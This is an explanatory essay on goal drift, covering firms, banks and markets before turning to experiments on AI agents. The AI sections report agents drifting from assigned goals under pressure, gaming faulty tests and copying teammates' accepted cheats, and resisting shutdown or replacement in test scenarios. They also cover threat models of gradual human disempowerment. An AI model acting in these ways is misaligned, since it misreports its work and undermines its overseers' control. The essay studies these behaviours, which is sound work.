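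*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) sets out a more basic objection from legal scholars. A board can stop almost any raider with a "poison pill", a plan that shrinks the raider's stake by letting every other shareholder buy new shares cheaply once that stake passes a set limit. Delaware's highest court approved such plans in 1985, and a board can adopt one in a day. If managers already had this defence, the later laws added little to it. Karpoff and Wittry reply that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, so the laws could still matter.

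*The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker, 2025), the newest version of that work, applies current statistical methods and finds "scant evidence" that the laws had any consistent effect on firms. The number of studies is another reason for caution. Karpoff and Wittry count 81 papers that have used these and similar laws. If the laws had no effect and each paper tested one outcome at the usual 5% standard, about four would still have reported an effect by chance.

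The quiet-life finding is therefore less secure than it looked in 2003. However, if the laws hardly changed the threat of a takeover, they are a poor test of how managers would behave without that threat, so the lack of an effect does not show that managers would behave well.

Takeover protection may also help some firms and harm others. Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, estimated how much investors valued an extra dollar held by a firm. Without a business combination law, the average was about 62 cents, because investors expected managers to waste some of the money. A law raised this value by about 24 cents on average but lowered it by 26 to 30 cents in firms with little competition. The gains appeared in firms that depended on a major business customer. Managers' security helps these firms do their work because such a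 customer may build a factory around one supplier's parts, but only if it trusts that no raider will buy the supplier and break its promises.

### Zombie firms

Lenders can also weaken competition by keeping failing firms open. A zombie firm is one that cannot pay its debts from its earnings but stays in business because someone keeps lending to it. (Unlike a zombie organisation, it may be hard at work.)

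A bank may lend more to a borrower that can't repay in order to avoid reporting a loss. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, which absorbs its losses, and regulators require at least $8 billion. It has lent $5 billion to a builder whose assets would sell for only $2 billion. If the bank forecloses, it loses $3 billion, its capital falls to $7 billion, and regulators may force it to raise money or close. If it lends the builder another $250 million to cover this year's interest, the old loan still looks sound and the bank still reports $10 billion of capital. The bank may lose more in the end, but its managers gain a year in which property prices could recover.

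Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap studied this practice in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008). After Japanese share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many large banks had loans that borrowers could not repay. The economists classed a listed firm as a zombie if it paid less interest than the safest borrowers would have paid on the same debts, since only a subsidy could explain such low payments. By this measure, about 30% of listed nonfinancial firms were zombies around 2000, though they held a smaller share of total assets.

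Competition continued, but it hurt healthy firms because the zombies did not shrink. A builder whose bank covers its losses can keep bidding below cost and employing workers whom a better builder would have hired. Caballero and his colleagues found that industries with more zombies created fewer jobs and had lower productivity, and that healthy firms in them invested and hired less than they otherwise would have.

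The banks' motive is fairly clear. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found in *Unnatural Selection* (2005) that Japanese banks were more likely to increase lending to the weakest firms when their own capital was close to the required minimum. Instead of directing savings to borrowers who could use them well, as banks are supposed to, they lent to firms whose failure would have exposed the banks' own weakness. Regulators had a reason to ignore this, since admitting the losses would have meant asking voters to pay for them.

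The harm to healthy firms is harder to establish, because a slump in an industry produces zombies and also hurts the other firms in it. Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini examined nearly all Italian bank lending to firms between 2004 and 2013. They too found that weak banks were slower to cut credit to failing firms, and that this made healthy firms somewhat more likely to fail. But the effect on healthy firms' growth was negligible.

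Economists also disagree about which firms to count as zombies. The OECD popularised a simpler test than the Japanese one. It defines a zombie as a firm at least ten years old whose profits have not covered its interest for three years in a row. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements applied this test to listed firms in 14 rich countries and found that the share of zombies rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to 12% in 2016. When they counted only those firms whose prospects investors also rated poorly, the 2016 figure fell to about 6%. This stricter test leaves out firms such as drug companies that lose money for years while developing a promising treatment.

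Neither version measures whether a bank is subsidising the firm. When interest rates rise, more firms fail the OECD's test because their interest bills go up, even though their lenders may be subsidising them less. A count based on subsidised interest could fall in the same year.

Keeping a struggling firm open is sometimes right. A hotel that loses all its guests in a pandemic may be sound two years later, and closing it would needlessly break up a trained staff. A lender that keeps lending because it expects such a recovery is making an investment. The Japanese practice differed because the decision depended on the bank's own condition as well as the borrower's prospects.

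### How calm builds fragility

Sometimes a financial system becomes fragile because it has been stable. The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of calm change how people borrow. Just after a crisis, lenders accept only borrowers who can repay both interest and principal from their income. After years with few defaults, they accept people who can cover only the interest and will need a new loan when the old one falls due. Eventually they accept people who can't cover even the interest and are relying on the price of their house or shares to rise. A small fall in prices can then ruin many borrowers at once.

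Suppose an investment fund borrows as much as it can without risking the loss of more than its own money in a bad year, which it defines as a fall in prices of twice their normal yearly fluctuation. If prices normally fluctuate by 10% a year, a bad year is a 20% fall, so the fund can hold $5 of assets for each $1 of its own. If prices calm down and fluctuate by only 5%, it can hold $10. If prices then fall by 12%, a fund holding $5 of assets loses 60 cents for each dollar of its own money and survives. A fund holding $10 loses $1.20 and fails, even though it followed the same rule.

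Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov describe a related effect, which they call the volatility paradox, in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model, specialists borrow to buy assets that they manage better than other people do. When the specialists lose money, they have to sell some of these assets to people who manage them less well and therefore pay less. The lower prices cause further losses and sales. If the economy's underlying risks shrink, specialists borrow more, so the danger from these forced sales does not go away and can even grow.

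Some historical evidence for this comes from *Learning from History* (2018), by Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, which used data on 60 countries going back as far as two centuries. It found that unusually low volatility in share prices was followed by rapid credit growth and a higher risk of a banking crisis. The link was weaker where regulation was tighter, which suggests that low volatility does not have to lead to a crisis.

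Minsky's lenders resemble NASA's O-ring engineers, and their standard for a safe loan is a floating goal. The lenders are not trying to preserve the financial system, and each may be acting sensibly on the evidence of the past ten years.

### Rescuing banks

Governments do try to preserve the system, but expecting a rescue can make lenders and banks behave in ways that leave it more fragile. Suppose a large bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would lose a quarter of their money if it did. They should charge an extra 0.5% a year to cover that risk. If they are sure the government would repay them, they don't need to charge extra. A bank that borrows $100 billion then saves $500 million a year, and its lenders have little reason to watch what it does with the money. Smaller banks don't get this discount, so a bank has an incentive to become too large for a government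 to let it fail.

In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and the official who supervised national banks told Congress that the government would not let the 11 largest fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990) that those banks' shares rose in response.

Officials may sincerely intend to stop rescuing banks and still be unable to. Before a crisis, a government should announce that it will never rescue anyone, so that lenders will be careful. Once a large bank is about to fail, rescuing it becomes the better choice, because the loans have already been made and a collapse would do immediate damage. Lenders can foresee this, so they discount the announcement. The survival of the largest banks can therefore become a standing priority of public policy, even though every government says it opposes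 rescues.

The case for rescues is that a collapse hurts the people finance is meant to serve. A bank lends most of its depositors' money for years at a time but promises to return it on demand. If enough depositors fear that the others will withdraw, even a sound bank can run out of cash. Firms that borrowed from a failed bank may not find another lender quickly, since a new lender does not know them. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich measured this effect in *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014). He compared American firms whose usual lenders were healthy when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 with firms whose lenders were in trouble. He attributed between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized firms in his sample over the next year to the loss of credit.

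A government can often protect these people without protecting the bank's owners and managers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators closed it, removed its senior managers and let its shareholders lose their money, but guaranteed every deposit. By the conflict test, the regulators put the bank's customers ahead of the bank. The guarantee went well beyond the insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor, so large depositors at other banks may now expect the same treatment and take less care over where they put their money.

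### Whether a market has a purpose

A system can drift from its purpose only if it has one, and a market may not have one. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people set up a firm or an agency to do something, whereas a market emerges as millions of people pursue different aims. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the housing market has drifted from its purpose.

Lawmakers design some markets for a purpose, which they usually write down. If a legislature creates a market in pollution permits and officials later issue extra permits to keep struggling factories open, an investigator can compare their decisions with the written purpose. Most markets have no such text, so it is better to ask about the purposes of the people and institutions involved in them.

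A firm's purpose depends on whom its managers answer to, and people have long disagreed about that. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money for shareholders as the law and ordinary ethics allow. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that firms should also serve workers, suppliers and communities. IMD's *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026) blames the focus on shareholders for making large companies short-sighted and short-lived. Whether Bertrand and Mullainathan's managers drifted therefore depends on which purpose the investigator starts from. Paying workers more at shareholders' expense is drift under Friedman's view but may be good management under the Roundtable's.

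A regulator's purpose is easier to establish because it is usually written in a statute. A bank supervisor who hides a bank's losses to protect depositors from a panic may be serving that purpose, while one who hides them to avoid criticism is not. The two supervisors' decisions can look identical for years, as they did in Japan.

The main social reason for allowing markets is that prices and competition direct work and money towards things people want. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it can stop happening even if no firm or regulator abandons its goal. Caballero and his colleagues describe an economy in which banks avoided reporting losses, zombie firms kept their staff employed and healthy firms sensibly declined to invest. Each responded to its own situation, and together they left people with less of what the market was supposed to provide.

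## Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers who study agencies and firms have difficulty separating drift from the effects of people's careers, pay and loyalties. AI agents have none of these, and researchers can run the same agent hundreds of times while changing one feature of its situation. The evidence about AI agents is therefore mostly experimental. Most of it comes from simulated tasks, and it goes out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months.

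### How an agent holds its goal

A language-model agent is an AI language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work toward an assigned goal over many steps. The goal is usually in the system prompt, the text at the start of the agent's record. At each step, the model processes the record and generates an action, and software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. After a few hours, the goal may be one paragraph in a record as long as a novel, most of which describes what the agent has already done.

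Training also gives the model tendencies, which may include helping whoever is asking, protecting private data, or continuing any pattern in the text. It does this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. These weights normally stay fixed while the agent works.

Drift can therefore happen within a task or during training. Within a task, the record can grow until the agent's actions no longer serve the goal at the top of it, and starting again with a clean record removes the problem. During training, developers change the weights, so any drift carries over to every later task.

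### A simulated investment fund

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift within a task by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and a list of stocks. The fast-growing companies were also the heavy emitters, so the agent could not serve both goals at once.

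The agent then came under pressure to pursue the other goal. If it was supposed to cut emissions, for example, a pension fund might complain by email that the policy was costing retirees money. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run of the same agent without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal when it was not under pressure, and 60% when it was, its drift score was 0.2. A score of 1 means complete drift. They counted any change in the opposite direction as 0, which slightly inflates the averages. Two runs that differed from the baseline by chance, one by 0.1 and the other by −0.1, would average 0.05 instead of 0.

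When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, so lack of ability was not the only cause. Messages were most effective at changing an agent's course when they presented the change as a way to help someone, which suggests that the models' training to be helpful contributed to the drift. Telling the agent emphatically that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

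A harder version of the test measured whether the agent would let a means replace its end. The researchers gave the agent the goal of cutting emissions but told it to maximise profit first, until the fund reached $5 billion, because a larger fund could make bigger environmental investments. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, switch to low-emission stocks and sell the others. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. They scored inaction separately, by how much of the final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks.

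| Model | Drift after the profit phase |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None through buying in 240 runs; slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Almost none through buying unless under pressure; more through inaction as the profit phase got longer |
| GPT-4o | More drift after longer profit phases |
| GPT-4o mini | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

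In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues described this danger, which they called intrinsification. An AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective, which is the machine version of goal displacement. The trading results show at most early signs of this. When researchers asked GPT-4o mini about its goal after a run with added pressure, it usually gave a different goal from the one in its prompt. But an agent that bought the right stocks without selling the old ones may have been continuing a habit rather than pursuing a new goal.

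To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower, so the distance between the goal and the latest action explained little of the original drift. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the amount of nonsense. They concluded that agents were mainly copying patterns in their own past behaviour. This second test is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that answers in nonsense also gets the maximum drift score without pursuing profit.

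These scores are out of date because companies have since replaced all four models. Arike and colleagues also advised against using the test to compare later models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did too well on it.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (March 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had them continue a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Two of them, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally moved even further from the goal. Models that reason in writing before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

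When the inherited record included a 32-quarter phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. A firm that replaces a model mid-task could therefore pass the old model's drift on to the new one.

Part of this may be misunderstanding rather than drift. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the setting when they tried a similar test in a simulated emergency room.

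In another of their experiments, some agents failed in the opposite way, by keeping a goal after their principal had changed it. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Researchers who tested only whether a model kept its original goal would count this failure as a success.

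Training can also pull an agent away from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, with comments in the code urging them to break the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of a security check, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth request, but it rarely broke a rule that put security first. Many users would welcome drift towards security, but anyone able to edit the code could invent a security problem to make the agent disobey a legitimate instruction. The direction of drift varied between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted away from privacy.

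### Longer tasks and lost instructions

The strongest evidence against frequent drift comes from much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from scratch, which typically took hours and around a thousand calls to the model. An AI reviewer sampled actions from each quarter of a run and judged whether they still served the task. It judged that 100% of GPT-6 Astra's sampled actions did, compared with 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to code when it was supposed only to plan.

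Even the best agent earned less than two-thirds of the marks for working features, so keeping to the goal did not guarantee success. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan more often near the end, but nearly always to do work that still served the goal. Bai and colleagues reasonably call this adaptation. Nobody pressed the agents to pursue another goal, so the study is a better guide to ordinary work than to work under pressure.

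Agents can also lose a goal when software summarizes the record of their work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces older parts of the record with a summary. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, describes a run in which Kimi K3 correctly identified an objective on a rooftop. After a summary it pursued a driving objective instead, and a later summary left out the original goal. The same model may have done better at building games because it had a written plan to return to.

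Standing rules are especially easy to lose in this way. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that agents that obeyed rules they could see broke them once a summary had left them out. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for basic safety norms, which models also learn in training. Copying the rules unchanged into the summary eliminated violations in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens (words or parts of words).

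This is control loss within a single agent, because each summary is a handover from the agent to its later self. Chen's results suggest that the losses are not random, so an agent could lose most of an organisation's own policies and still look safe in a general test.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for it, only early proposals. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents exceed their permissions, reports that an average of 33.7% of attempts per task succeeded without exceeding them. The other two-thirds include attempts that failed but stayed within permissions, so their share is not a rate of drift. Drift is also hard to detect while an agent works because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)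 explains, it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

### Drift through training

Training can give a system the wrong goal even when the developers reward the right one. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents collected keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although half the keys were now useless.

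These agents treated a means as an end, but their goal did not drift after training. Their goal had been to collect keys from the beginning, but nobody could distinguish it from the goal of opening chests until the ratio of keys to chests changed. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It would have looked like drift to a user who saw the agents perform well for months and then fail when conditions changed.

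Repeated retraining could cause true drift. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, consider a model that starts out with the goals its developers intended. Each modification might change those goals slightly. Developers correct the changes they detect, so the remaining changes are increasingly those their tests miss. This is a form of persistence selection in which detection, rather than closure, determines what is removed.

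In Clymer and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 agents, the share with the intended goals fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 1,000 therefore reduced the share by about as much as going from 10 to 100. The decline slowed because developers also removed the agents that drifted fastest. A small experiment with real models was inconclusive. Retraining caused little drift in a Llama model, while in GPT-4o mini bad behaviour increased and then decreased. The researchers think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, though it might hold for more capable ones.

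### When nobody owns the whole task

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and a team can behave differently from its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

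The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much of each goal to give up, as in the conflict test for organisations.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on the other.

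Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Coders in teams kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the finished software or to fix a problem when they found one. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. The AI model that identified these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task less well.

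Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for meeting them and could change anyone's code. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a similar remedy worked for teams writing consulting proposals, but they tested only Claude models.

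The difference in behavior between a team and a single agent is not in itself drift, because the team may have behaved that way from its first day. But a company that replaced single agents with teams to save time could move away from its safety goal without anyone deciding to.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a change that grew over time. Agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases.

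Agents working in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label partly as permission to cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. But a cheat also showed agents how to pass the tests. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the file still cheated.

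Vaid also planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. A warning worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The habit depended largely on the conversation record. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid did not change any model's weights, so these experiments do not show whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting drift if it entered a later model's training data.

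### Survival as a means to other goals

The idea that AI systems might protect themselves is older than language-model agents. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces it to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and later work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent has a goal that its actions can advance.
2. It cannot act after someone switches it off.
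3. It therefore has a reason to keep running, whatever the goal is.

Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same means, including survival and resources. A program whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to avoid being switched off during a game, even if it has no fear of death and nobody programmed it to survive.

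The argument establishes a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a job and its replacement would have a 95% chance. If the agent cares only about the job, it should let itself be replaced. If its goal includes obeying its principal, it also has a reason to stop when the principal tells it to.

An agent that resists replacement only because it must keep running to do its task has not drifted, since its original goal is intact and explains the resistance. Under intrinsification, survival has become an end in itself, so the agent would refuse a replacement that could do the job better, and the job would suffer. Changing the task would remove only the first agent's reason to resist, so the two cases call for different responses.

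### What tests of self-preservation show

In tests up to 2026, some models interfered with a shutdown when they had unfinished work, and some acted harmfully in fictional scenarios in which people planned to replace them. The rates varied widely between models. Chin notes that researchers designed these situations to provoke rare behaviour, and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour from its own scenario in real use. Later Claude models scored at or near zero on that scenario.

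Ambiguous instructions are one possible explanation. If an agent is told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a study of 13 models in which Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after researchers tried to make the instruction clearer. When they specified that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. This drop suggests that stating the priority mattered a great deal, although ambiguity alone does not easily explain the 67% rate. Most of the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

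Role-play is another possible explanation. Models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a dramatic scenario may prompt them to continue such a story. Clymer and colleagues think that most misbehaviour seen so far resembles either how a character in the training data would act or something that training directly rewarded.

Training may also reward persistence in general. Chin reports that Palisade Research, which runs shutdown tests, suggests models learn to get round obstacles because developers reward them for correctly solving mathematics and coding problems. A shutdown would then be another obstacle to get round. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if ambiguous instructions caused it, but they might only partly suppress a habit learned in training.

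None of these explanations requires a goal of surviving. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise notes that a model's choice to keep running in its test does not demonstrate a motive. It also cites research on models that acted to preserve a different model, which concern for their own survival would not readily explain.

Most shutdown tests cannot show that survival has displaced the task, because the model has to stay on to finish the task. Both aims conflict with a person's instruction to stop, so a model that resists could be pursuing either. A better test would make staying on bad for the task, or vary whether the model is the system facing replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach, using decisions about replacing software. If a model favours the existing system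 only when it is that system, the merits of the two systems cannot explain its choice.

Low rates of resistance may also be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may look safer than it is. In Anthropic's scenario, Claude was more likely to misbehave when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning.

### Which human mechanisms carry over

| Mechanism in organisations | Evidence in AI agents |
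|---|---|
| Instructions get lost as people pass them on | Measured, when software summarises an agent's record |
| People copy colleagues who game a measure | Measured, though one model resisted completely |
| Nobody takes responsibility for the whole | Measured in Claude teams |
| A means becomes an end | Early signs in older models and simple game agents |
| Systems last because their faults go unnoticed | Simulated only |
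| Targets slide towards recent performance | Analogy |
| Staff protect their jobs, budgets and reputations | Analogy |

AI agents can show the same pattern as human organizations without sharing its cause. Hospital managers may copy a rival's false figures because they fear losing their jobs. Vaid's agents had no jobs to lose, yet they copied a cheat after little more than a label and a working example. Firing or fining an agent would make no sense as a remedy, but correcting the label helped somewhat.

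The trading agents switched between two goals instead of accepting a lower standard for one, so their drift differs from a floating goal. The similarity is that agents imitate their own past behaviour. Researchers could look for a floating goal by giving an agent a numerical target and then a temporary setback.

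## Institutions that hand their work to AI

An institution can drift even if every AI system it uses follows its instructions. Suppose a tax office, a bank and a newspaper each replace most of their staff with obedient AI systems. All three may do their work better, but they need people less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if this happened throughout a society, people could permanently lose their influence over it without any AI system trying to take power.

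### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, governments need taxes and the consent of the people they govern, and ideas need people's attention to spread.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative in almost all these roles. It can do the work, generate the taxable profits, enforce the law, and choose and pass on what others read.
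3. Firms and governments that keep people in these roles lose ground to those that replace them.
4. Institutions can then keep running and competing while serving people badly, because neglecting people costs them little.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that protect workers.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the change.

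Kulveit and colleagues put the first step more strongly, saying that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". Retired people seem to be a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. A defender could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to need them, and that there has never been a society in which hardly anyone's work mattered. If so, history can't settle the question.

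The third step relies on institutions that favour their own continuation, but they do not need a motive to survive. If firms that keep their human staff go bankrupt more often, persistence selection leaves an economy of firms that replaced theirs. Selection explains less about states, because they rarely disappear. A government is more likely to automate because it fears falling behind a rival. This fear is an incentive rather than a form of selection, and governments can sometimes reduce it by agreement.

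### Losing control without an AI taking it

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger in which there may be no rogue AI system to shut down. Each system does what its owner wants, and each owner has a good reason to keep it. In the more familiar story about dangerous AI, a single system acquires a goal of its own, deceives its developers and resists being switched off. Its developers could in principle prevent this by training it better or shutting it down in time.

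*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it. Suppose one AI system plans a town's buses, another assigns hospital appointments and a third manages the roads, each adjusting to the other two. If residents vote to move a bus route and nobody at the council can work out how to do it without disrupting the hospital, the residents have lost some control, even though none of the systems had the goal of keeping the old route.

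*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but no longer shape important decisions. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A society could go through the first five steps and still recover, so the sixth step needs separate evidence.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

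Suppose a country of 30 million people raises $100 billion a year in tax, mostly from wages and household spending. Years later, automated firms make most of its goods and earn $600 billion in profit, which the government taxes at 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's wages and spending | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax from automated firms | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| Revenue lost if people earn and spend a tenth less | 8% | 1% |
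| Revenue lost if a tenth of the automated firms leave | 2% | 9% |

Before the change, a government that let schools and hospitals decline would eventually have lost revenue, and a general strike would have hurt it within weeks. After the change, neither would affect it much. If a cold winter forces it to choose between electricity for homes and electricity for data centres, it now has a financial reason to choose the data centres. It also has twice as much money, so it could afford better schools than before, but it has lost a financial reason to provide them.

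Three other sources of influence remain:

- **Voting** does not depend on anyone's work. It may weaken if the automated firms pay for campaigns, or if AI systems select most of what voters read. A government that ignores an election has also usually needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and some have refused. Automated police might not.
- **Courts** can still stop the government from breaking the law. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and they can't do much about a lawful budget that neglects people.
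- **Ownership** could replace wages as a source of income. If a public fund held half the automated firms, its share of their profits after tax would be $210 billion, or $7,000 a year for each citizen. People would have a say in how the firms behave only if the fund used its votes as a shareholder on their behalf.

Countries that live on oil revenue are the nearest real comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found no such effect in general. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. But even oil states need people to staff hospitals, shops and armies, so they are a milder test than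 full automation would be.

### Two models of how the change could become permanent

Papers published in 2026 try to explain why people might be unable to take back work they have handed to AI. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, start from an institution that wants to keep down the costs of human reviewers, AI and delay. It removes human review from routine decisions first, because that saves money and time, and then from less routine ones.

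Suppose an agency begins by having people check every decision its AI makes. Each year, managers drop the checks on the safest fifth of the decisions that people still review. After five years people check 33% of decisions, and after ten years 11%. Each year's cut may have been sensible, but nobody proposed ending most human review.

Meanwhile, the policy becomes harder to reverse. Shu and Wei point out that managers redesign other work around the AI's output, cut staff and let the procedures for unusual cases lapse. An agency that changes its mind after a year can call back its old reviewers, but after ten years it may have to train new ones with nobody left who has done the job. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for when an organisation keeps up its visible output while running down the skills and apprenticeships it will need later.

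Shu and Wei also show why a low error rate may not be enough when an AI makes many decisions. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year has about a 1% annual chance of such a loss. At a million decisions a year, the chance is 63%. These figures assume that the decisions are independent and that the AI does not improve as its workload grows.

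The paper is theoretical, and Shu and Wei say that other researchers still need to calibrate it for particular sectors. Some of its results come almost directly from its assumptions. For example, one proposition is that decisions become harder to trace to a person as AI makes more of them, but the proof assumes that traceability falls as the number of routes through AI systems rises.

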